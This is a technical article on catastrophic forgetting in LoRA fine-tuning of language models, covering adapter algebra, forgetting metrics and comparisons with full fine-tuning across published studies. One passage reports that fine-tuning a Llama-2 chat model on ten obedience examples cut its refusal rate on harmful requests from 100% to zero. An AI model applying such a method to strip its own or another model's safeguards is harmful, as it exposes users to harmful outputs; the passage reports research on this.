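# Catastrophic forgetting in LoRA fine-tuning of language models, and how replay compares with regularisation

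## LoRA, and how a model with frozen weights can forget

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training a neural network on something new makes it lose abilities it had already learned. In large language models, this usually happens during fine-tuning, when a developer takes a model already trained on huge amounts of general text and trains it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as medical questions or one company's code. As the model learns the new task, it may get worse at arithmetic or at following instructions, even though the new examples had nothing to do with either.

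Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead of retraining the whole model. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman (2025) describes it as the leading method for fine-tuning a large network by training a much smaller set of parameters. LoRA leaves all the original weights unchanged and trains a few added matrices alongside them, but the model still forgets. In *TRACE* (2023), a benchmark that trains a model on eight tasks in a row, two Llama-2 chat models became markedly worse at following instructions under all three training methods compared, and they declined most with LoRA.

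The problem is much older than these language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the seventeen single-digit sums that involve adding one, then trained it on the sums that involve adding two. According to French (1999), *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of the new ones, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth trial. Roger Ratcliff found the same effect in other networks. McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff attributed the forgetting to the single set of shared weights, which stores old and new knowledge in the same numbers and also lets such networks generalise.

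### What LoRA trains

A language model multiplies vectors by large matrices of numbers, called weights. Each token (a word or a piece of one) enters as a vector, passes through many layers of these matrices, and comes out as a set of probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the training examples become more probable. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, so each new task produces a complete new copy of the model.

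Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted to avoid those copies. Their guess was that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself, simple enough to write as the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. W stays frozen. Only A and B, which together make up the adapter, receive any training. An input vector x goes through both routes at once, and the layer adds up the results:

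W′x = Wx + (α/r)BAx

In the lower route, A first turns x, a vector of k numbers, into just r numbers, each of which measures how far x points along one row of A. B then turns those r numbers into a vector of d numbers, which is added to the ordinary output. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model initially gives exactly the same outputs as the base model, the pretrained model to which the adapter is attached.

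A square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a common size in models of about seven billion parameters, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At r = 16, B and A each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the original count. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used a smaller adapter (r = 4, on two matrices in each attention layer) and cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred fine-tuned versions that share one copy of the base model need about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

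The number r, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can have. At rank 1, the adapter adds the same vector to every output, in an amount that depends on the input. At rank 16, it can add any mixture of sixteen vectors. A higher rank lets the adapter learn a wider range of changes but adds parameters to train.

LoRA multiplies the adapter's output by α/r, where α is a scaling constant and r is the rank. Hu and colleagues fixed α and divided by r so that they would not have to retune everything else when they changed the rank, and Schulman explains why the division makes the best learning rate roughly independent of rank. An example in Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation sets α equal to r, which makes the factor 1, while other researchers set α to twice r. Neither setting limits the size of the change to the weights, because the entries in A and B can grow throughout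 training, so even a rank-1 change can be enormous.

### Why frozen weights do not protect old abilities

A model's abilities depend on its outputs, which are computed with W′. For an input x that the base model already handled well, the layer's output shifts by (α/r)BAx. This shift is ordinarily zero only if x is orthogonal to every row of A. W itself is unchanged, but later layers receive only the sum of Wx and the shift.

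A 2×2 example shows both outcomes. W has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). The adapter has rank 1 and α/r = 1, with A the row (1, 1) and B the column (1, 0). BA then has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so W′ = W + BA has the rows (3, 1) and (0, 1).

| Input | Ax | Base output Wx | Adapted output W′x |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-task input (1, 1) | 2 | (2, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Old input (1, −1) | 0 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
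| Old input (1, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |

The adapter produces the correct output for the new input. The output for the first old input doesn't change, because that input's two components cancel in A. The second old input partly overlaps with the new one, so its output changes from (2, 0) to (3, 0), even though no training example included it.

A in this example points the same way as the new input because of how gradient descent updates it. If g is the gradient of the new task's loss at the layer's output, each step of plain gradient descent changes A by a multiple of Bᵀgxᵀ, which moves each row of A along the new input x. This change is computed without the old inputs, so nothing steers it away from them.

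Even a low-rank adapter can change how the model processes old text, because old and new text share vocabulary and grammar, so their vectors inside the model overlap. If inputs instead pointed in random directions, a rank-16 adapter on 4,096 dimensions would have little to act on, since on average only 0.4% of a vector's squared length would lie outside the 4,080-dimensional space that the adapter ignores. The layers also compound the effect. An adapter normally covers many matrices, and a shift in one layer's output shifts the next layer's input, even where the next layer's own adapter would have had no effect on the original input.

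The algebra shows only that the model's outputs on old inputs can change while the adapter is active, even though W is frozen. Forgetting does not necessarily follow, because the most probable next token may stay the same, and the change occasionally helps.

### Taking the adapter away

Because LoRA freezes the base model's weights, removing the adapter restores the original model with all its abilities. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* documents one command that switches off all adapters and another that chooses among several held in memory. Forgetting caused by an adapter is therefore reversible, whereas a fully fine-tuned model can be reliably restored only from a saved copy of the original.

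For most purposes, switching the adapter off is a limited remedy, because it recovers the old skills by removing the new one. People who fine-tune a model on medical text generally want it to keep following instructions and doing arithmetic while it answers medical questions, and a single request may need both the new skill and an old one.

Often the adapter can't simply be switched off, because developers have added (α/r)BA into W and stored the sum to avoid extra computation at run time. Recovering W then requires subtracting the adapter, which someone who receives only the merged model can't do. A smaller problem is that merging can slightly change the model's answers. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), adapters merged into 16-bit weights gave slightly different answers from the same adapters left separate. Only 3 of 51 models met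 the researchers' preset standard, which included agreement on 99% of test prompts. The researchers suspect that 16-bit storage rounds some small updates away.

Merging several adapters adds their shifts together. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) added four public adapters (for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine) to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The share of correct answers fell from 0.707 to 0.603 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 0.628 to 0.445 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The researchers had first removed defective adapters. When they left in one made for a different version of Llama, the drop on GSM8K roughly doubled. Halving the strength of all four adapters brought GSM8K back to 0.705 but HumanEval only to 0.561. None of the four improved GSM8K even when used alone, so the recovery on that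 test partly reflects how little there was to gain from them.

### A separate adapter for each task

The obvious alternative is to train one adapter per task and load the right one for each request. Training on the second task then leaves the first task's adapter unchanged. According to the survey *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2024), designs of this type can reach zero forgetting if the task is known or correctly inferred, so the difficulty shifts from training to choosing the right adapter.

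*CaLLM* (Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren, 2026) describes a system that chooses an adapter automatically. It passes a batch of prompts through the frozen base model, averages the internal vectors, compares that average with one stored for each adapter, and loads the adapter with the nearest match. The system was tested on the eight TRACE tasks with Gemma 3 12B. A single LoRA adapter trained on all eight tasks in sequence ended with an average score of 0.16, below the 0.29 of the base model without fine-tuning. On C-STANCE, which involves classifying the stance of Chinese texts, its score fell from 0.62 to 0.03. That is worse than guessing, which suggests that the model had stopped answering in the expected form, though it may have lost other abilities too. With separate adapters and automatic selection, the average score was 0.41.

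That is a large gain, but the C-STANCE score with separate adapters was 0.43, still below the base model's 0.62. Separation keeps tasks from damaging one another, but it doesn't help when an adapter makes the model worse while it is active. When the researchers allowed only four adapters for the eight tasks, unrelated tasks had to share, and performance on earlier tasks fell sharply again. Their system also had an easier choice than a public service would, because in these tests it judged a batch of prompts from a single task, whereas a service receives mixed requests one at a time. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes a method that chooses adapters for each input by scoring those available and adding together the weighted outputs of the best few. However, when several adapters are active together, their shifts add up on the same input, much as in a merged model.

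### Two things a model can forget

The results so far mix two kinds of forgetting. In backbone forgetting, the model with its adapter active loses abilities that the base model had before any fine-tuning. One round of fine-tuning is enough to cause this. Earlier-task forgetting occurs only when the model learns tasks in sequence, and learning a later task makes it worse at an earlier one. The survey *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* makes the same distinction, using the terms "vertical" and "horizontal" forgetting.

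Under LoRA, backbone forgetting and earlier-task forgetting work differently. In backbone forgetting, the old knowledge is still in the frozen weights W, but the adapter's contribution masks it. In earlier-task forgetting with a single adapter, the knowledge of task one is in the trainable matrices A and B. Training on task two overwrites it, just as training on the twos addition facts overwrote the ones facts in McCloskey and Cohen's network. Removing the adapter restores the base model, but restoring task one requires a copy of the adapter saved before training on task two.

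The two kinds of forgetting also differ in what data is available. A developer who has trained on a sequence of tasks usually still has the data for the earlier ones, or could have kept some, but the company that trained the base model rarely shares its training data. Success against one kind of forgetting does not ensure success against the other. *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025), which compares LoRA methods designed to preserve earlier tasks, reports that general abilities such as instruction following often still declined after training on the TRACE sequence.

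### Stability against plasticity

An adapter with B held at zero would leave the model unchanged, so it would neither forget nor learn anything. French describes the general problem as designing a system "simultaneously sensitive to, but not radically disrupted by, new input". Researchers call the capacity to learn new things plasticity and the capacity to keep old ones stability. In *Parameter-Efficient Continual Fine-Tuning*, a survey of methods like LoRA, Coleman, Quarantiello and colleagues (2025) conclude that training few parameters does not remove the conflict between plasticity and stability, and that these methods remain vulnerable to catastrophic forgetting.

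A low forgetting score means little without a measure of how much the model learned. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports five runs in which BERT, a small, older language model, was fine-tuned on a sequence of tasks. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and only 0.6% with LoRA, but average accuracy over the tasks at the end was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA. LoRA's final accuracy was lower because the model had learned less, even though it kept nearly everything it learned. Rank affects the same trade-off between learning and forgetting. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found that higher ranks generally learned more and forgot more in their experiments on code and mathematics.

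Any remedy has to improve on this trade-off, and the main types intervene at different points. Replay mixes old data, or stand-ins for it, into the new training data, so that the loss depends on old inputs. Weight-space protection penalises or restricts changes to the parameters, often most heavily where old abilities seem to depend on them. Feature-space protection penalises changes in the model's activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Output-space protection penalises departures from the base model's next-token probabilities but leaves the inside of the model free to change.

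## How forgetting is measured

Researchers measure forgetting by testing a model, fine-tuning it, and testing it again. The result depends heavily on which tests they choose, because a model can lose one ability while keeping another, and on many tests correct answers count as wrong if they are in the wrong format.

### Averages before and after fine-tuning

The simplest way to measure backbone forgetting is to average a model's scores on several general benchmarks and see how far the average falls after fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) uses six benchmarks that are common in this research.

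| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday event |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python programs that pass a set of checks |
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level |
| TruthfulQA | Answering questions without repeating popular misconceptions |
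| WinoGrande | Working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to |

Other researchers measure forgetting with different benchmarks. Biderman and colleagues averaged scores on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They trained some of their models on code, so they used HumanEval to measure learning rather than forgetting. Whether a benchmark measures learning or forgetting depends on the target task.

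An average can hide large changes that cancel out. *TRACE* reports a "General Ability Delta", the average change from the original model over six general benchmarks. After full fine-tuning on the eight TRACE tasks, the smaller Llama-2 chat model's average fell by only 2.58 points. But its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 26.08 to 3.49, and its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell by 10 points. Gains of 10 points on reading questions in several languages and 7 points on yes-or-no questions about a passage offset most of these losses.

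A single benchmark score can also hide forgetting. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning may have kept the same 60, or lost 15 and gained 15 others. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue that these gains don't cancel the losses, since learning about one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They therefore compare answers question by question, and count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right.

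Some of those changes are just luck, because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer correctly the first time and wrongly the second. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many by assuming that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the k options. If accuracy is a before fine-tuning and a′ afterwards, the share of questions that should change from right to wrong by luck is

(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − a′)

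The first factor estimates the share of questions the model answered correctly by chance before fine-tuning, and the second is the share it answered wrongly afterwards. With four options and 60% accuracy both times, the result is 0.4/3 × 0.4, or about 5%. So of the 15 correct answers the model lost, about 5 may have been correct by chance and about 10 may have been forgotten. The correction is rough because models' guesses often favour particular options.

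Harmon and colleagues applied this method to almost 30 combinations of model and training stage. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, generally caused low to moderate forgetting. The losses were largest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved, so a single average would have combined losses with gains. These models came from large developers' own training pipelines, so the results are weak evidence of how much a small LoRA run forgets.

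### Accuracy over a sequence of tasks

Measuring how much a model forgets a task requires testing it more than once, because the baseline is its score just after learning that task. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) proposed testing the model on every task after each stage of training and recording the results in a matrix R, where R_ij is the accuracy on task j after the model has finished training on task i.

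The table below shows an invented example with three tasks. The matrix R consists of the last three rows of the three task columns, so it excludes the base model's scores and the general test.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | General test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 40 | 35 | 60 |
| After training on task 1 | 80 | 42 | 35 | 50 |
| After training on task 2 | 70 | 75 | 38 | 40 |
| After training on task 3 | 65 | 70 | 90 | 30 |

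Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change on the earlier tasks between the moment the model learned each one and the end of the sequence. For T tasks,

BWT = [(R_T1 − R_11) + (R_T2 − R_22) + … + (R_T,T−1 − R_T−1,T−1)] / (T − 1)

In the example, BWT is [(65 − 80) + (70 − 75)]/2 = −10, so the model lost an average of 10 points on the first two tasks. Many papers reverse the sign and report "average forgetting" of 10. *TRACE* divides by T instead of T − 1, which would give −6.7 for the same results, so BWT figures from different papers are not always comparable.

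Now suppose a better training method brings scores on the first two tasks back to 80 and 75 by the end of the sequence. BWT is then zero. The general test score may still have fallen from 60 to 30, which is severe backbone forgetting, but this doesn't affect BWT because the formula includes only the tasks in the sequence.

In the experiments that introduced TRACE, researchers trained five chat models on the eight tasks while replaying some earlier data. Backward transfer (BWT) was between 0.2% and 2.6% for all five, so on average the models were slightly better at the earlier tasks at the end of the sequence than when they had just learned them. Yet all five scored below 9% on GSM8K afterwards. The smaller Llama-2 model, which had the best BWT, fell from 26.08% to 3.03%.

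TRACE has eight tasks, each with 5,000 training examples. Four of them are answering school science questions, summarising city council meetings, simplifying German news articles and completing Python code. A fifth is judging whether statements from the US central bank favour higher or lower interest rates. The remaining three are the Chinese stance-classification task C-STANCE and two sets of arithmetic problems.

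Experiments with TRACE also differ in task order. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) uses two common orders, one ending with the German articles and the other with the science questions. *TRACE* found that training on the science questions improved general reasoning while training on the other tasks reduced it, so a model tested just after the science questions may seem to have forgotten less.

An older type of benchmark uses only text classification. The standard sequence has five datasets: AG News, Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews, DBpedia and Yahoo Answers. A longer sequence adds ten more, including film reviews and several tests of language understanding. Both take little compute to run and are easy to score, since each answer is one of a few labels. However, TRACE points out that a widely used instruction-tuning collection includes these datasets, so a modern model may have learned the tasks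 before the experiment begins. The sequences also don't test whether a model can still write code or follow complicated instructions.

BWT is an average, so it can hide a very large loss on one task. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, BERT with LoRA forgot only 0.6% over a sequence of four tasks, but an average of 5.6% over six. On MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, it lost between 35.8 and 37.5 points. That is more than the total loss of 28 points across the five earlier tasks (5 × 5.6), so the other four must have improved slightly overall.

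Even the MRPC figure is hard to interpret. About 68% of the sentence pairs in the test's validation set mean the same thing, so a model that always answered yes would score 68%, and one that always answered no would score 32%. Switching from always yes to always no would lower the score by about 36 points, very close to the loss the study found. The model may have changed its default answer without losing any ability to compare sentences.

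### Loss on general text

Researchers can also measure forgetting by checking how well the model predicts ordinary text. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Researchers average this loss over many tokens, and some report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting partly as the rise in this loss on general text that the model had not trained on.

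Loss is more sensitive than accuracy because it changes whenever the probability of the correct next word does. Suppose fine-tuning lowers that probability from 0.60 to 0.45, and no other word has a probability above 0.30. The loss rises from 0.51 to 0.80, but accuracy doesn't change because the correct word is still the most probable. Accuracy can also change when the loss barely does. If the probability of the correct word falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and that of the only alternative rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the loss increases by just 0.04, but the model's answer is now wrong.

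Loss and accuracy can also differ because they measure different things. Most words in ordinary prose depend on grammar and common phrases, so a model could lose a specialised skill with little effect on its average loss. Conversely, a model trained to write short clinical notes may have a higher loss on chatty web pages even if it has forgotten none of the information in them.

The two measures can rank methods differently. Thede and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on German text with two kinds of replay, one with a fixed share of old data and one with a changing share. Compared with the fixed share, the changing share led to a much smaller rise in loss on general text (0.076 versus 0.130) but a slightly larger fall in accuracy on general tasks (2.7 points versus 2.3).

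### Learning and forgetting together

A model may forget little only because it learned little. In this invented example, method A appears to be much safer than method B:

| | Target task | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 60 |
| Method A | 45 | 59 |
| Method B | 70 | 52 |
| Method B, stopped early | 50 | 60 |

Method B is the better choice, even for someone who needs only a small improvement on the target task. With early stopping, it learned twice as much of the task as method A and lost nothing on the general benchmarks. Without early stopping, it lost 8 points on those benchmarks, while method A lost only 1 but barely learned the task.

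In experiments by Riemer and colleagues, models fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA lost an average of 15.4 points on six general benchmarks and gained 2.5 points on the target tasks. A strong penalty for departing from the base model's predictions reduced the average loss to zero, but it also cut the gain to 0.7 points. The loss and the gain can't be combined into one score, because the researchers measured learning by how closely the models' answers resembled reference answers, and a point on that scale isn't equivalent to a point on the general benchmarks.

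A fair comparison of methods uses the learning-forgetting frontier, which is the best retention a method reaches at each level of target-task performance. To find it, researchers train many versions of a model with the same method, varying settings such as the length of training, the rank or the strength of a penalty. They then plot each version's learning against its retention and discard any version that another beats on both measures. Biderman and colleagues drew such plots for LoRA and full fine-tuning, with one point for each model. If one method's frontier is higher everywhere, that method is better. If the frontiers cross, the better choice depends on how much the model needs to learn.

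A frontier can also make a method that needs a lot of tuning look better than it would in practice. Researchers pick the best results after seeing all of them, whereas a developer has to choose the settings in advance or do many training runs. Thede and colleagues make this point about their own comparison, in which they produced the fixed-replay frontier by trying many different amounts of old data.

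### What a falling score means

A model may score lower because it has lost the necessary knowledge, because it no longer answers in the expected format, or because it no longer identifies the task correctly from the question. Most benchmarks can't distinguish between these causes.

Under the TRACE scoring rules, the format of an answer can greatly affect its score. According to *SAE-FD* (2026), four of the eight tasks require the output to match the reference answer exactly, and the science questions are marked on the first character alone. If the correct option is B, a model that outputs "The answer is B" gets no credit, because the first character is T. Harmon and colleagues saw a similar problem in models specialised for code, which could answer a question about a US president and then add a block of code, making the intended answer hard to extract. Scoring the same outputs both strictly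 and for content shows how much of a loss comes from the format.

The collapse on GSM8K after training on TRACE may partly reflect a change in how the model answers. The answers in the two TRACE arithmetic tasks are numbers with no working, whereas GSM8K problems usually take several steps. A model that has learned to give a number immediately could fail at those problems even if it can still do each step. This would also fit the finding that training on the science questions, which come with explanations, improved general reasoning.

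Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested directly whether a model still has knowledge it seems to have forgotten. They argue that performance depends on both a model's knowledge and its task alignment, their term for the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. They call forgetting spurious when performance falls because of lost alignment.

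In one study, researchers invented 200,000 people so that they could control exactly which facts the model learned. Each person had a birthday, a birth city, a university, a degree subject, an employer and an employer's city. The researchers trained a new model on biographies of 100,000 of these people, then taught it to answer questions about them. Finally, they trained it for 62,500 steps on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 of these steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

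The researchers then tried to recover the lost answers. They took copies of the model from different points in training, briefly retrained each one on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained nothing about the people in the test, so the model could answer correctly only if it still remembered them. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies taken in the first 150 steps, and to 96% for copies taken at the end. The model had therefore kept almost all of the knowledge it appeared to have forgotten.

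This is strong evidence that the facts had survived, but not that they were easy to recover. The retraining used half of the original people, or 50,000, with six questions each, which makes about 300,000 questions in the right format. A developer who no longer has the old data couldn't do this, and a user gets the wrong answer whether or not the facts survived.

Zheng and colleagues also found signs of spurious forgetting in ordinary models. They fine-tuned a Llama-2 chat model on ten examples designed to make it completely obedient, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to zero. Training on ten refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. This result is less convincing than the one with the invented people, because a model might relearn a simple behaviour like refusing from ten examples, whereas it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. In another test,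 a Llama-3 model's accuracy on some TRACE tasks fell sharply, occasionally to zero, then recovered as the model trained on later tasks.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that temporary and lasting forgetting can happen in the same training run. This is the main objection to treating all forgetting as spurious. They also used invented people, but divided them into two groups, A and B, and drew the answers about each group from separate lists. For example, people in group A might come only from one set of cities, and people in group B only from another. After the model had learned both groups, they trained it on new people.

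The two runs differed only in their new data. When the new people's answers came only from group B's lists, the model's recall of group A collapsed almost immediately. It partly recovered as training continued, although group A never reappeared in the training data, and later began a slow, lasting decline. When the new people's answers came from both groups' lists, recall of both groups declined slowly and steadily, with no sudden collapse.

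Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a shift that all the old facts share. Questions about different people use the same wording, so their vectors inside the model overlap, and learning the new answers shifts them all in the same direction. The old facts remain distinct from one another, but the model is now biased towards answers from group B's lists. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shared shift begins to interfere with the new answers too, and training reverses much of it. Subtracting the shared shift removed the collapse but not the slow decline, which came from smaller changes that differed for each fact and kept accumulating.

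OLMo 2 1B, a small language model trained on real text, showed a similar pattern. After the model learned facts about invented people, its recall of older facts collapsed and then recovered. After it learned which companies made various real products, its recall of older facts kept falling and never recovered. Yet removing a single direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of the older facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did not. So even when further training doesn't reverse a loss, the model may mostly have lost access to the facts rather than the facts themselves. These results come from only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts differed in several ways, so it is less certain why recall recovered after only one of them.

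Both studies changed the models' own weights in their main experiments. LoRA freezes those weights, so backbone forgetting under LoRA is always a loss of access to knowledge still stored in them, though reversing it with the adapter active may still take a lot of retraining. Forgetting of earlier tasks, however, can be permanent.

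## Whether LoRA alone prevents forgetting

The simplest way to limit forgetting would be to use LoRA alone, with careful settings. An adapter of rank r can change each weight matrix in at most r directions, so it has less scope than full fine-tuning to disrupt the model's existing abilities. If that is enough protection, developers don't need to replay old data or add a regularisation penalty, and they keep LoRA's savings in memory and storage.

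The claim that LoRA alone prevents forgetting could mean that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when both learn the same amount. It could also mean that LoRA forgets so little that no further remedy is worth adding, which is a much stronger claim. Most of the evidence concerns the comparison with full fine-tuning.

### The 2024 result

The main source for the position is the 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues, who trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics. For each subject, they tested both continued pretraining and instruction tuning. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages. Instruction tuning used repeated passes over 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, or 103 million tokens of mathematical ones. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and for each method chose the learning rate (the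 setting that controls the size of each training step) at which the model learned most.

| Training data | Target score, LoRA | Target score, full | General average, LoRA | General average, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 0.224 | 0.263 | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| Code instructions | 0.498 | 0.497 | 0.509 | 0.414 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.203 | 0.293 | 0.616 | 0.613 |
| Mathematical instructions | 0.634 | 0.642 | 0.567 | 0.559 |

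The target scores are each method's best on HumanEval (for code) or GSM8K (for mathematics). LoRA's figures are for rank 256, except the general average of 0.509, which is for rank 64. In some rows, the general average comes from later in training than the target score, so the two don't describe the same model.

The difference is largest for code instructions. The fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 on the three general benchmarks, not far above the roughly 0.33 expected from guessing, while LoRA at rank 64 scored considerably higher. But LoRA at rank 64 also learned less, scoring 0.417 on HumanEval after four passes through the data, compared with a best of 0.497 for full fine-tuning. The results at rank 256 are better evidence for LoRA, because it matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and still forgot less. Weight decay and dropout are two standard ways to prevent overfitting, but fully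 fine-tuned models that used them forgot about as much as those that didn't.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* reports a more qualified finding than its title suggests. In mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting on mathematical instructions. The paper concludes that LoRA seems preferable for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

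### Forgetting at equal accuracy

LoRA can forget less than full fine-tuning even when both learn a task equally well. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, on six text-classification tasks and got equivalent accuracy from the two methods. After training on each task, the fully fine-tuned model was worse than the LoRA model at predicting words in a sample of RoBERTa's pretraining text.

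This answers the objection for easy tasks on a small model. It is weaker evidence about larger models, because two classifiers can reach the same accuracy even if one has changed far more than the task required. Full fine-tuning might have reached the same accuracy with less forgetting at a lower learning rate or in a shorter run.

The same researchers found that LoRA's advantage depends on its settings. With the scaling constant α fixed at 8 instead of set to twice the rank, LoRA reached the same target accuracy but forgot much more. They also varied the learning rate on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. At high rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, and the extra forgetting didn't bring higher accuracy.

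LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA at every rank they tried, and fastest at the lowest ranks. They attribute this to intruder dimensions, strong new directions that each adapter adds to the weight matrices. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, by contrast, LoRA forgot far less than full fine-tuning over a sequence of four tasks. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

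### A fairer test for full fine-tuning

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting at the learning rate that was best for learning. But a developer who cares about forgetting can fully fine-tune at a lower rate, which makes the model learn less and forget less, much as LoRA does. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) therefore trained models with each method at many learning rates, saved them partway through training, and compared the least forgetting each method achieved at each level of learning.

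They pretrained GPT-2 small, then fine-tuned it separately on general instructions, mathematics and code. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned model that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning also gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting when they trained Llama-2-7B on the mathematical instructions that Biderman and colleagues had used. When they compared the methods only at the learning rate where each learned best, LoRA learned less and forgot less, as in the 2024 results. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. At the learning rate where it learns best, full fine-tuning forgets more than LoRA, but it may not at a lower rate.

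The advantage of full fine-tuning also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Full fine-tuning had the best frontier when it used the same optimiser as pretraining. Liu and colleagues explain this with an approximation. At the end of pretraining, the gradient of the pretraining loss is close to zero, so a small change ΔW to one layer raises that loss roughly in proportion to

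½ E‖ΔWx‖²

where x is the layer's input on pretraining text and E is the average over that text. With LoRA, ΔWx is the adapter's shift (α/r)BAx. The optimiser used in pretraining affects what typical inputs x look like. For example, AdamW, the most common optimiser, produces vectors with a few large entries and many small ones. Under the researchers' assumptions, updates from the same family of optimisers shift such inputs least for a given amount of learning, and a product of two thin matrices generally can't match those updates. The theory relies on several simplifications, but the measured frontiers don't depend on it.

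Liu and colleagues tested code, where the case for LoRA is strongest, only on GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. On a 7-billion-parameter model, they tested only mathematics, where the 2024 study had already found a slight advantage for full fine-tuning. LoRA's advantage on code at rank 256 may disappear if more learning rates are tried, but their experiments don't show that it does.

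### Two cases where LoRA did badly

In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) found that LoRA was worse than full fine-tuning at both learning and retention. They wanted to teach Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the contents of 178 official Brazilian clinical guidelines. Other language models rewrote the guidelines as paraphrases, encyclopaedia-style articles, and questions and answers. One such model produced a training set of about 18 million tokens, and four produced a larger one of about 70 million.

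| | Clinical true/false | Clinical open questions | General average | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.4 | 27.9 | 68.8 | 79.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, smaller set | 69.6 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 75.8 |
| LoRA, smaller set | 67.2 | 65.2 | 62.8 | 68.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, larger set | 71.1 | 86.3 | 64.1 | 69.3 |
| LoRA, larger set | 70.3 | 77.1 | 61.1 | 65.6 |

On the smaller set, LoRA lowered the general average by 6.0 points, compared with 1.9 for full fine-tuning, and learned slightly less. On the larger set, it lowered the average by 7.7 points, compared with 4.7, and learned much less on the open questions. The general average covers five tests: three of medical knowledge in Portuguese, a Brazilian university entrance exam, and the instruction-following test IFEval. IFEval scores fell most, but even without them, LoRA lost an average of 4.7 points on the smaller set, compared with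 1.5 for full fine-tuning.

Abonizio and colleagues suggest that intruder dimensions caused LoRA's losses, but they didn't examine the weights to check. They also don't report the LoRA run's rank or learning rate, so a poor choice of settings could explain the result. A third method, full fine-tuning with an equal share of general web text mixed in, raised the general average on the smaller set slightly, from 66.9 to 67.4, but lowered the true/false score from 69.6 to 63.8. On the larger set, it barely changed the general average.

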